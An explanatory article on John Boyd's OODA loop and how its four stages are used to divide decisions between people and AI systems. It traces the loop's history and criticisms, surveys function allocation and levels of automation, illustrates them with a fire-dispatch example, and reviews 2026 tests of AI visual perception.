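# The OODA Loop in Human-AI Teams: Dividing Decisions and Finding Where the Interface Matters Most

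## What is the OODA loop?

The OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) is a model of how a person or organisation makes decisions against an opponent, or in any situation that keeps changing. It was developed by John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who later advised the Pentagon. The model grew out of air combat and has since spread well beyond it. The Government of Canada's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* (2023) lists it among the most popular decision-making frameworks in Western militaries, and cites Dell and the lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro as businesses with similar processes.

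Observing means gathering information about the situation. Orienting means interpreting that information in light of experience, assumptions and goals. Deciding means generating options and choosing among them, and acting means carrying out the choice. The action changes the situation, which gives the decision-maker something new to observe, and the loop repeats. Boyd's own version is much less tidy, and the differences matter to anyone who wants to give part of the loop to a machine.

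### From air combat to a sketch

Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War. Its pilots had a better view out of the cockpit than their opponents did, so they could spot a change, judge it and respond sooner. Boyd credited this for the Americans' success, according to David Bryant in *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model* (2004), a paper from Canada's defence research agency that mostly criticises the loop. In the late 1950s, as an instructor at the Air Force's Fighter Weapons School, Boyd noticed that a pilot who switched abruptly from expected to unexpected moves confused the opponent for a moment and gained a chance to strike. Boyd came to call this a "fast transient", and Chet Richards, in *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020), identifies it as the basis of Boyd's later thinking about opponents' loops.

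Boyd set out the theory in a 1976 essay, "Destruction and Creation," where he argued that people make sense of a changing world by repeatedly taking their picture of it apart and building a new one. Leslie Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* connects this process to the orient stage, as the way people find out whether their understanding needs to change. Boyd then spent about a decade on a long briefing, *Patterns of Conflict*, finished in 1986. Over these years, he extended the idea from dogfights to campaigns and strategy, as Michael Raska's *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (2025) recounts.

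Accounts disagree about when the loop appeared. Bryant dates it to the mid-1950s. *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on the Boyd website Slightly East of New, finds the term in use by the mid-1970s, at that point only in the phrase "operating inside the OODA loop". The later date looks safer for the term because Boyd's surviving briefings support it, though the flying experience behind the idea is certainly older.

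Boyd used the term for some twenty years without defining it in writing. Richards, who worked with Boyd on the final graphic, reports in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) that "OODA loop" stands by itself on only 5 of the 319 slides Boyd made before the last briefing, and that none of the five defines it. Richards received a pencil draft of the diagram in early 1995, and the two argued for months about the arrows inside the orient box, such as which should be solid and which dashed. Boyd eventually gave up on the distinctions and connected every element to every other with solid lines. He completed the briefing, *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, by January 1996 and died in March 1997. He called the drawing a "sketch", and Richards suspects he would have drawn more versions.

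Richards also explains that Boyd wanted the sketch to help show where a good "implicit repertoire" comes from and how people add to it as circumstances change. This repertoire is the set of practices they know so well that they can use them without stopping to think. People depend on it in a conflict, but they have time to train only some of the possible practices.

### What the sketch contains

An appendix to Boyd's collected briefings, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, reproduces the OODA loop diagram, which runs from observation on the left to action on the right.

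Observation takes in three inputs from the world, which Boyd labelled outside information, unfolding circumstances, and unfolding interaction with the environment. A pilot's instruments and radio supply outside information. Unfolding circumstances include the other aircraft's turn and a change in the weather. Unfolding interaction with the environment covers what happens because of the pilot's own moves.

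Orientation has five elements. Blaha separates the three that people bring with them (genetic heritage, cultural traditions and previous experiences) from the two that develop during the event: new information, and analyses and synthesis, the work of breaking that information down and putting it together. Each element affects the others. For example, experience affects how a pilot interprets new information, and the new information may show that the experience was misleading.

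Boyd also labeled decision "hypothesis" and action "test". In his model, a decision is a guess about what will work, and the action tests that guess. "Feed forward" arrows carry results from each stage to the next, and feedback arrows run from both decision and action back to observation.

Boyd called the remaining two arrows "implicit guidance and control", and both start at orientation. One leads back to observation, because what people already believe affects where they look and what they notice. The other leads to action, bypassing decision. It represents a trained response, in which somebody recognises the situation and acts without weighing options. Richards holds that most action in a conflict should take this route.

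The popular picture of the loop leaves all this out. It has four boxes in a circle, and every lap must pass through every box. Speed is then almost the only thing that can vary, so the advice becomes to go round faster than the other side. Jim Storr, a British officer whom Richards quotes, used simple arithmetic to show that this picture cannot be right. An army division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to execute it, so a lap would take 36 hours or more, but divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concluded that "there is no OODA loop" because observing, orienting and acting go on continuously, with decisions now and then.

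Richards answers that Boyd never drew the circle. That is true, but Boyd was partly responsible for the four-box version. By Richards's own account, Boyd described the loop in talks much as the circle shows it, and *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* finds that he was still presenting it as a plain sequence in 1989.

### Why Boyd put Orient at the centre

Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point where an army concentrates its effort, because, as the arrows in the loop show, it affects what a person looks for, which options come to mind, and which actions need no deliberation. Better sensors are of little help to someone with a wrong picture of the situation, who will tend to misread the extra data too. In *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, an essay in the newsletter Contraptions, Venkatesh Rao draws orientation in the middle of a triangle made of the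 other three steps. In his version, observing, deciding and acting flow into one another, while orientation monitors them and occasionally interrupts.

This also explains the phrase "getting inside" an opponent's loop, which Boyd never defined either. He came closest in a slide in *Patterns of Conflict*, where he recommends going through the four activities "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity" than the adversary, so speed is only one of three elements. The aim is to change the situation faster than opponents can understand it, so that they respond to circumstances that no longer exist. Boyd listed the effects on opponents in a 1987 briefing. Brian Price notes in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (2023) that the list is in order of severity, from uncertainty and doubt through confusion and fear to chaos.

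An adversary can do this without being especially fast. Rao describes one who feeds the victim a false picture, so that the victim's own decisions and actions, though competent in themselves, cause the damage. Deciding later can also sometimes be an advantage. Richards mentions research on car design, where a company can finish a new model sooner by delaying its decisions, provided that it never has to reopen them. *Tempo*, the rate at which a decision-maker completes loops relative to an opponent or to events, is therefore something to adjust. Rao advises always being faster in some situations and sometimes being faster in the rest.

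### A fire call, stage by stage

Suppose a dispatcher takes a call about smoke from a third-floor window. The dispatcher *observes* the caller's words, the address on a map and a board showing each fire engine's position. A minute later, someone two streets away also reports smoke.

To *orient*, the dispatcher combines these with things no caller has mentioned. The houses on that street are old and have timber floors, and people are asleep at this hour. The wind is blowing towards the second caller, so there is probably only one fire. The dispatcher must then *decide* whether to send both engines from the nearest station or keep one back in case of another emergency, and *acts* by sending both. The first crew radios back feedback that the fire is in a rear building the ladder cannot reach, which gives the dispatcher a new problem.

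The example also shows Boyd's two implicit arrows. The dispatcher asked "Is anyone inside?" because experience suggested the question, so orientation guided observation. If the dispatcher alerted the nearest crew while the caller was still talking, as an experienced dispatcher might, orientation led to action without a separate decision.

Suppose the dispatcher now works with two AI programs. One transcribes the calls and groups those that seem to concern the same fire, and the other recommends which engines to send. The dispatcher and the programs form a *human-AI team*, which is one or more people and AI systems whose work depends on each other and serves a shared goal. Some researchers require more of a team. McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, have in mind machines that can cope with novel problems and coordinate with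 their teammates as peers.

A *hand-off* is a point where a person's output becomes a machine's input, or the reverse. In the dispatch room, for example, the program's grouping of the calls goes to the dispatcher, and any correction the dispatcher makes goes back to the program. The *interface* is everything a hand-off passes through, including displays, alerts, controls, explanations and procedures. A rule that the dispatcher must confirm each recommendation within twenty seconds is therefore part of the interface.

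The same four stages apply to decisions of very different sizes. *Tactical* decisions concern single engagements, such as how to fight one fire. *Operational* decisions concern campaigns that link many engagements, such as which fires to fight first and where to move crews during a week of wildfires. *Strategic* decisions set the aims and limits of the whole effort, such as what a region will protect no matter what and what it will let burn. Bryant describes how military writers fit the loops of different commands inside one another, with a platoon's loop inside a company's and a company's inside a battalion's. Each commander relies on the results of the smaller loops. All three units are usually classed as tactical, but the nesting can continue to higher levels.

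### Does the model explain anything?

Bryant argues that the OODA loop explains very little. In his view, a good theory of decision-making describes how people actually think and predicts what they will do in a particular situation. The loop names four broad activities but doesn't explain how anyone performs them. If the dispatcher had forgotten to ask whether anyone was inside, one analyst might call that a failure to observe, another a failure to orient, since the dispatcher should have thought to ask given the hour, and a third a poor decision about how to use the call. The model provides no way to choose among these explanations. Rao likes the loop but compares it to Freud's division of the mind, as a model that is useful to people who know its limits but was drawn up before the science existed to support it.

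Bryant's other main objection is that the loop treats decision-making as driven by incoming data. It starts with observation, but a great deal of psychology has found that people need concepts and goals before they can tell which facts are relevant. Bryant suspects that armies that think of decision-making as a matter of getting more information will buy more sensors and computers, which may not improve their commanders' decisions.

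Bryant's criticism seems right about the four-box circle but is only partly right about Boyd's sketch, where the arrow from orientation back to observation represents the influence that Bryant finds missing. Bryant concedes in a note to the later article *Rethinking OODA* (2006) that Boyd probably did not mean to exclude this influence. In a jet fight there are few aircraft to watch and the pilot's tasks are highly structured, so expectations influence what the pilot observes without being noticed. Bryant's point about goals still holds, however, because none of Boyd's five elements of orientation is a goal or a plan. Definitions of the orient stage that mention goals, including the one above, have added them to Boyd's account.

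Some critics tried to repair the loop. In 2004, Robert Rousseau and Richard Breton proposed a modular version, the M-OODA, which Blaha summarises. They replaced the four names with more exact tasks: data-gathering, situation-understanding, action-selection and action-implementation. Each task is a module with a process, a state and a control. In the dispatch room, the situation-understanding process would be matching calls to places, the state would be the picture so far, and the control would determine whether that picture is good enough to pass on. The modular design lets a programmer build the loop and give a software agent one of its own. Other versions add theories of how people make sense of situations, or delays between stages.

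Bryant wanted a replacement. The critique-explore-compare-adapt loop, or CECA, first appeared in Bryant's 2003 technical report of that name, and it starts from a plan. Planning produces a *conceptual model*, a description of how the commander wants events to go over time. Beside it stands a *situation model* of how things currently are. The four phases work on the gap between the two:

- *Critique*: ask what would ruin the plan if it turned out to be false. If crews intend to hold a wildfire at a river, a change of wind is an obvious candidate.
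- *Explore*: send for that information in particular, here wind readings from the ridge, while a filter lets through only those other reports that might matter.
- *Compare*: look for places where the situation no longer matches the plan. Evidence against the plan is worth more than evidence for it.
- *Adapt*: ignore the mismatch if it is minor, change the means, or change the goal itself.

In CECA, action runs continuously alongside the phases instead of being one of them. The conceptual model directs it, so people can act without finishing a cycle first. This deals with Storr's objection more neatly than the OODA loop can. But Bryant admits that people who search only for information relevant to their plan may miss something they never thought of. CECA seems to suit a staff running a campaign better than the dispatcher, who answers the phone with standing procedures but no plan for the particular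 fire.

Defenders of Boyd mostly reply that his critics are attacking the wrong target. After two retired Army colonels published "Goodbye, OODA Loop" in 2011, Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* (2011) replied that they had been looking at the wrong picture. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* makes the same point about Army critics who attacked only the four-step shorthand. Blaha goes further, describing the loop as "a conceptual or descriptive model, not a detailed process model" that is valuable as a common language for reasoning about different decision-makers, human or machine. Richards, in the post *Boyd's OODA "Loop": What and why?*, denies that it is a model of decision-making at all.

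These replies are persuasive, but they limit what the loop can be used for. Tim Grant and Bas Kooter (2005), in *Comparing OODA & other models as Operational View C2 Architecture*, observed that armed forces had in effect adopted the loop as their process model for command and control (directing forces), although Boyd was interested in strategy. If the loop is only a vocabulary, it cannot justify a system design or show that completing it faster wins. It can give people from different trades the same four words for the parts of a decision, but evidence about those parts has to come from elsewhere.

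The OODA loop has lasted as a vocabulary. McCarthy and colleagues, at the American company Sonalysts, asked twelve people whether the loop was a good metaphor for joint all-domain command and control, a US concept for connecting the sensors of every military service so that commanders can act within hours instead of days. Seven said yes, two said no, two thought it possible, and one did not know. This is thin support, since all twelve worked for Sonalysts and five of them, despite their military backgrounds, could not say how teams of this kind are structured. The two who said no offered alternatives: a network of links and nodes, and the six-phase process that US forces use for joint targeting.

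## How can the four stages be used to divide work between people and machines?

Engineers divided work between people and machines long before anyone used Boyd's four stages to do it. They call this *function allocation*, assigning each part of a task to a person, a machine or both. The best-known early method compared what people and machines are good at. Engineers using later methods split the task into stages much like Boyd's and decide how much of each stage the machine should do.

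### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the design of a future air traffic control system. One page compares people with "present-day machines" in eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*.

People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a rule), and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (from a rule to a case), and doing many things at once.

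If the list is read literally, each function goes to whichever side does it better. Fitts did not sort the statements by stage, but most fit easily into one. Detecting faint signals belongs to Observe, recognising patterns and reasoning inductively to Orient, exercising judgement to Decide, and applying force quickly and precisely to Act. With the machines of 1951, people would therefore keep most of the first three stages, except the calculations, and machines would take over much of the fourth.

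*The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that the approach was later nicknamed MABA-MABA, from "Men Are Better At, Machines Are Better At". Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than the nickname suggests. They wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. They doubted that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill. In 1962 Fitts called the list a trap he had fallen into and the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

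The list omits tasks that people and machines both do badly, which probably need redesigning before anyone allocates them, and tasks that both do well. It also treats the allocation as permanent, although a controller may want much less help when watching two aircraft than when watching twenty.

Critics also found a paradox in the comparison. To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms, but an exact description lets the engineer build a machine to do that work. Jordan concluded in 1963 that this way of thinking leads engineers to design people out of the system. Fitts had seen the difficulty a year earlier, and held that where no machine could match a person, this only showed how little psychologists understood the person's work. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list includes abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that no one could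 describe mechanically. Machine learning has weakened this reply. A program that learns from examples can do inductive work without anyone first describing how people do it, so several entries on the human side may no longer belong there.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of how designers behave, not as a method for them to follow. Designers do tend to give machines data collection and routine control, and people diagnosis and planning. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, still give people the overall mission and high-level decisions, and machines data processing and assigned tasks. This pattern is good evidence of how designers divide work, but much weaker evidence that they divide it well.

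### From a list to a scale

Fitts's list allows only two answers for each function, but the same 1951 report described four possible roles for air traffic controllers. They ranged from fully automatic control, with no stated role for a person, to people in charge with better data and displays. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, drew up a finer scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave it the form that most people now cite. In outline, its ten *levels of automation* are:

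1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it judges this necessary.
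10. It decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

The scale gave designers a way to discuss partial automation, but it deals almost entirely with deciding and acting. For example, two systems that each recommend one option are both at level 4, even if one shows the person all the radar returns and the other shows only those it rates as important. A person using the second system is far less able to disagree with its recommendation.

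A single scale also cannot represent a team in which machine autonomy and human involvement are both high. It suggests that the person loses whatever control the machine gains, an idea that recent researchers mostly reject. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares ten related concepts and rates human-AI teams as high in both autonomy and involvement.

### Four functions, each with its own level

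Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with the first problem by giving a system four levels of automation instead of one. They derived four functions from a deliberately simple account of how people process information, and a designer can automate each function to a different degree.

*Information acquisition* is sensing and recording data. At a low level of automation, a machine might steer a camera across a scene. At a higher level, it ranks or highlights the data, and at a still higher level, it filters the data so that the person sees only the items it has selected.

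*Information analysis* means drawing inferences from the data. A simple machine might project an aircraft's course a few minutes ahead. A more advanced one combines many readings into a single value or a summary suited to the situation.

*Decision selection* is choosing among options, and the ten-level scale applies to it almost unchanged. *Action implementation* is carrying out the choice. Its level of automation depends on how much of the work the machine does in place of the person's hand or voice, as when a photocopier sorts and staples pages.

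The designer then chooses which functions to automate and a provisional level of automation for each. Next, the designer considers how these levels would affect the person: whether the workload becomes too high or too low, whether the person still understands the situation, whether they are likely to stop checking the machine, and whether their skills will fade. If the levels pass, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong action would be, and may have to go back and change the levels. Parasuraman and colleagues accept high levels for acquisition and analysis if the machine is reliable enough, but are more cautious about decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers have since run experiments on the effects of automating each stage.

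The four functions closely resemble Boyd's four stages, and people often treat them as equivalent. The table shows the usual mapping and what it leaves out.

| Function | OODA stage | Low level | High level | What the stage has that the function lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Observe | Steers a sensor | Shows only selected items | The influence of beliefs on where to look |
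| Information analysis | Orient | Projects a trend | Combines many readings into one assessment | Reframing the problem; culture, experience and goals |
| Decision selection | Decide | Lists the options | Chooses without asking | Treating the choice as a guess that may be wrong |
| Action implementation | Act | Helps with manual work | Carries out the whole action | Using the result to test the guess |

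The mapping is weakest at Orient. Suppose several callers report a smell of smoke but no flames, and the dispatcher's call-grouping program correctly puts them together. The dispatcher remembers that a chemical works stands upwind and realises that this may not be a fire, so the decision becomes whether to tell people to stay indoors rather than which engines to send. Raising the program's level of analysis would not produce this reframing, because the level measures how much of a specified analysis the machine does, and here the specification was too narrow. An AI system with a wider brief might well suggest a chemical leak, but the four-function model has no separate place to record that ability.

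The stages also overlap. Filtering counts as information acquisition, but before a machine can filter, somebody has to decide what is relevant, which is part of orienting. A designer who automates only Observe may therefore have automated some of Orient without noticing. Boyd's arrow from orientation straight to action causes a different problem, because it leaves no separate decision for a machine to take over.

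Other labels for the stages only partly solve this problem. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) matches the OODA stages to perception, cognition, decision-making and actuation. "Cognition" suits Orient better than "information analysis" because it includes problem solving and learning. But the paper's description of cognition also includes decision-making, which therefore appears in two stages.

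The mapping is still useful for describing a machine, provided that nobody assumes the second row covers everything Boyd meant by orientation.

### The profile of a dispatch room

An *automation profile* gives a system's level for each function. Take the fire dispatch room with its two programs, one for transcribing and grouping calls and one for recommending engines:

- *Information acquisition* is fairly high. The program transcribes every call, but the dispatcher still hears the callers and can ask them questions.
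- *Information analysis* is in the middle. The program groups the calls, and the dispatcher can split a group that looks wrong. Working out what is burning and who might be inside remains the dispatcher's job.
- *Decision selection* is at level 5 if the second program sends its recommended engines only once the dispatcher approves.
- *Action implementation* is mixed. The program alerts the crews after approval, but people drive the engines and fight the fire.

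The third entry depends on what happens when the dispatcher's twenty seconds run out. The system is at level 5 if the recommendation lapses and at level 6 if the engines leave anyway, even though the screen, the program and the dispatcher are the same in both cases.

A system's level of automation can vary widely across the four functions, and a single number for the whole system can hide these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues cite THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which had high automation in the first three functions and low automation in the fourth, so that a person kept control of the action.

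### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually describe control over a machine by the person's position. A person *in the loop* must approve each action, one *on the loop* can watch the machine and stop it, and one *out of the loop* takes no part while it runs. On the ten-level scale, levels 1 to 5 keep the person in the loop, because nothing happens without their consent. Level 6 puts them on the loop, and level 7 may too if the action is slow enough for them to stop it after being told about it. Level 10 puts them out of the loop, and levels 8 and 9 usually come close to doing so.

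These positions apply to one function at a time. A dispatcher who approves every engine is in the loop for that decision, but would be out of the loop for observation if the program silently discarded calls it judged to be hoaxes. An official who says a system "has a human in the loop" therefore tells us little without naming the function.

A position does not guarantee influence either. Someone who can stop a machine in principle may lack the time or information to know when they should. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the grounds that nobody can stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it. Fitts and his co-authors gave much the same advice in 1951.

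"Out of the loop" also has an older meaning in automation research. It describes people who are supposed to supervise a machine but have lost track of what it is doing, even though they may have full formal power to intervene. Blaha uses the term in this sense and argues that it can also apply to a machine that has lost track of the person.

### Giving the machine its own loop

The approaches so far divide one task between the person and the machine. Blaha instead gives the machine a complete OODA loop and asks how it should connect with the person's. In the Observe stage, the machine takes in sensor readings, network messages and other data, and feedback on its own activity. In the Decide stage, it may make several decisions in parallel during a single pass through the loop.

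The machine's Orient stage differs most from the human one. Blaha replaces three of Boyd's five elements:

- *Chip architecture* takes the place of genetic heritage, as the physical structure that the machine starts with.
- The *operating system* takes the place of cultural traditions, since it determines the formats and languages in which everything else has to work.
- *Machine intelligence* takes the place of previous experience. It covers the machine's algorithms and databases and whatever it has learned in training.

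The other two, new information and analyses and synthesis, keep their names but work differently inside a computer.

The parallels are uneven. Culture affects what people conclude about the world, but changing a program's operating system rarely changes its conclusions. Nearly everything that matters falls under machine intelligence, which covers anything from a table of rules to a large language model. Like Boyd, Blaha leaves goals out of Orient, and this omission matters more for a machine because someone built it for a purpose.

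Blaha's description of the machine's Act stage is also out of date. In 2018, Blaha expected most machine actions to stay inside the computer, between the incoming data and the user's display. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents that plan work in several steps, run code and make decisions independently, so a current machine may do far more than prepare a display.

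Blaha then adds a sixth element, *human models*, that has no counterpart in Boyd's sketch. These are mathematical or computational models of the person using the machine, which let it estimate the person's state and predict what they will do. Blaha borrows the example of a future fighter jet that monitors more than 1,000 streams of data about the aircraft and also models the pilot, to assess whether they are about to lose consciousness from lack of oxygen, whether they sound calm, and whether they trust the drone flying beside them. Blaha considers this an advantage that only the machine can have, because engineers can program a machine with a model of human reasoning but cannot program a person to reason like a machine. Even if the machine's reasoning is logical, an incorrect model of the pilot can lead it to the wrong action, such as taking over from someone who has gone quiet because they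 are concentrating.

### Concurrent and integrated loops

Blaha connects the two loops in two ways. In *concurrent* loops, the person and the machine work in parallel and occasionally exchange messages. Each message enters the recipient's Observe stage as one input among many, and has no effect until the recipient notices and interprets it. An unmanned aircraft sent into defended airspace might work this way, staying out of contact with its operator until it is safe to transmit.

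The advantage is that neither has to wait for the other. But they share no memory and communicate over a noisy channel, so their understanding of the situation can diverge. If a message is late or never arrives, the recipient acts on incomplete information and may not know that anything is missing. If one waits for a reply, they lose the benefit of working in parallel.

In *integrated* loops, one agent's Act feeds directly into the other's Observe. A satellite operator sees the satellite only through the machine's displays, and the machine observes the operator's commands. Cyber defence is similar, since nobody can see network traffic directly. Blaha wants the machine to show the operator its decisions as well as the results of its actions, so the operator can tell what it is doing and how much to rely on it.

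Integrated loops fail differently, because the joint activity stops if either agent drops out. A flexible system could fall back on concurrent working, for instance during a shift change, with the machine running until the next operator takes over. But it would miss any change that only a person could report to it. The design also creates a less visible danger, which Blaha does not discuss at length. An operator who sees the world only through the machine has no independent view to compare with the display, so an error in the machine's information becomes an error in the operator's understanding.

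In the dispatch room, the dispatcher can directly check some of the machine's information but not all of it. The dispatcher hears the same call that the transcription program transcribes, so the dispatcher can catch a wrong address in the transcript. But the dispatcher depends on the engine map to know where the engines are. If the map shows an engine at its station when it is across town, only a radio call to the crew will reveal the mistake.

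Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, add a third cycle for the team as a whole. The person and the AI each explore the world, update their own understanding, and then share the parts that the other needs. The team uses this shared information to form a common understanding and make a plan, which determines who does what next. When both have acted, the situation has changed and the cycle begins again. The team therefore revises function allocation as it works. This suits changing conditions better than a profile fixed at the design stage, but the team must spend time on coordination. Gao and colleagues propose a framework and do not test whether the benefit justifies that time.

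### Does automation remove work or change it?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the whole approach. In their view, methods descended from Fitts's list rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one piece of a job and leave the rest as it was. They argue that automation transforms the way people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strengths "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often unexpected ones, rather than replacing a human weakness. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

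The transcription program is an example of what they mean. It takes over note-taking but creates other work that no one allocated. The dispatcher now has to read the transcript while listening, learn which street names the program tends to get wrong, and decide when a mistake is worth correcting. After a year of this, the dispatcher may also be slow at taking notes when the program fails.

The objection is strong against Fitts's list but weaker against the four-function model. Two years before Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their procedure includes checks for changes in workload and skill. Even so, the resulting profile records only the machine's share of each function, so it leaves out the dispatcher's new job of checking transcripts.

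In a reply to the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning, who study working control rooms, agree that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that the models' predictions often fail to match what people see in real operations. These doubts apply to any division by stages, including one that uses Boyd's.

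De Winter and Dodou answer that engineers cannot use theories of partnership between people and machines to decide whether to automate a given function, and that these theories are hard to test because they predict so little. This criticism seems right, though limited. Somebody building the dispatch system has to decide whether the program or the dispatcher alerts the crew, and cannot do so from the phrase "get along together" alone.

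Most later work keeps function allocation but extends it to cover the extra jobs. *Requirements for effective function allocation* separates *taskwork*, the activities needed to reach the goal, from *teamwork*, the coordination of whoever is doing them. Every allocation of taskwork creates some teamwork, and each person or machine must be able to handle all its functions together. Checking transcripts would count as teamwork, so a designer could ask whether the dispatcher has time for it during a busy hour. This answers much of the objection, but only for extra work that the designer foresees. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* reports that most methods still mainly compare the capabilities of individual people and machines, with cost, regulation and safety at work as secondary factors.

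In a 2019 review of allocation methods, Roth, Sushereba and Militello recommend combining several methods because each reveals different problems. They advise designers to analyse what the work demands, try different ways of distributing it, examine how the people and machines depend on one another, and compare the advantages and disadvantages of each arrangement. Designers should do this for both routine and unexpected conditions. For the dispatch room, that would mean planning for an ordinary day and for a night when a storm brings in hundreds of calls and the transcription program stops working.

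The 2025 reviews go further towards flexible roles but do not settle how to assign them. Chen and colleagues still count role allocation among the field's main challenges. Lou and colleagues argue that a team needs both *role specification*, so that everyone knows their job, and *role fluidity*, so that jobs can change with the situation. These two needs can conflict. If the program's role changes, a dispatcher who is unsure whether it is currently sending engines or only recommending them may leave a fire unattended. Lou and colleagues also point out that an AI system cannot be fully responsible for its decisions. This may give designers a reason to keep a person in charge of a decision that the machine makes better, but only if that person has enough time and information to take responsibility for it.

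## Are people or machines better at observing and orienting?

Anyone filling in an automation profile has to judge how well the person and the machine would each do a stage alone. Fitts's list gave people the advantage in most of Observe and Orient. Test results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. Machines can take in far more material than people, and they have matched human experts on some tests of interpretation. But they still misread some images that people find easy, and an opponent can deceive them with tricks that would fool few people.

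### Volume and endurance

Machines' clearest advantage over people is how much they can watch and for how long. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) argues against relying on AI in military command but accepts that it could monitor many data feeds at once and point out unexpected patterns in surveillance.

Forecasting contests on the website Metaculus illustrate the difference in stamina. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night. Competing *bots*, programs that use AI models to search the news and make a forecast, had an hour and a half for each question. Professional forecasters had three days per question and answered a third as many. People working in shifts could keep up with the bots' schedule, but they would cost far more.

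This lead is only useful if the machine reads each item correctly, and how often it does so depends on the kind of item.

### Reliability on unusual images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One has a picture of a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers began with questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, and wrote four variants of each, changing details such as the names or the layout. They kept a family, meaning a question and its variants, only if at least three out of four people had answered the original question correctly without tools and the family had no ambiguities or other flaws. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four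 questions.

Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues scored the answers in two main ways. The single-try score is the share of all attempts that were correct. The consistency score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. If *c* of the six attempts at a question were correct, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. One mistake in six cuts this chance to 5/15, or a third, while the single-try score for that question is 83%. The family's consistency score is the product of the chances for its four questions.

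The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% for consistency. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent at 92.4%. The consistency score is more informative for a machine that watches a camera all day, because similar scenes will recur many times and the machine has to be right each time.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), and many involved partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. The 73% is partly due to the choice of questions, 58% of which include an image. But the nine best models were also less consistent on questions with images (64% to 89%) than on text-only questions (83% to 97%).

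Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on vision tasks. This suggests that the model often misreads the picture at the start, and that more reasoning does little to correct the error.

The human results don't show that people are better at these questions. On the original question in each family, a person working alone was right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had selected questions that models failed and people passed. All four people answered correctly on only 86 of the 136 questions. The 16-answer score has no human equivalent because nobody asked the same person the same question repeatedly.

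People and models differ more in the kinds of mistakes they make than in how many they make. Among the questions the researchers first considered, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the order was reversed for the models. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do better in the categories where people did worse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but easily counted objects and read text in images.

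Checking one model's reading of an image against another's would catch some mistakes, but different models often fail on the same picture. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of visual perception, found that eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model at perceiving colour.

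People's largest recent lead over machines is on puzzles that require looking over a picture several times, such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 such puzzles (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Those results are from July, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the gap may well be smaller now.

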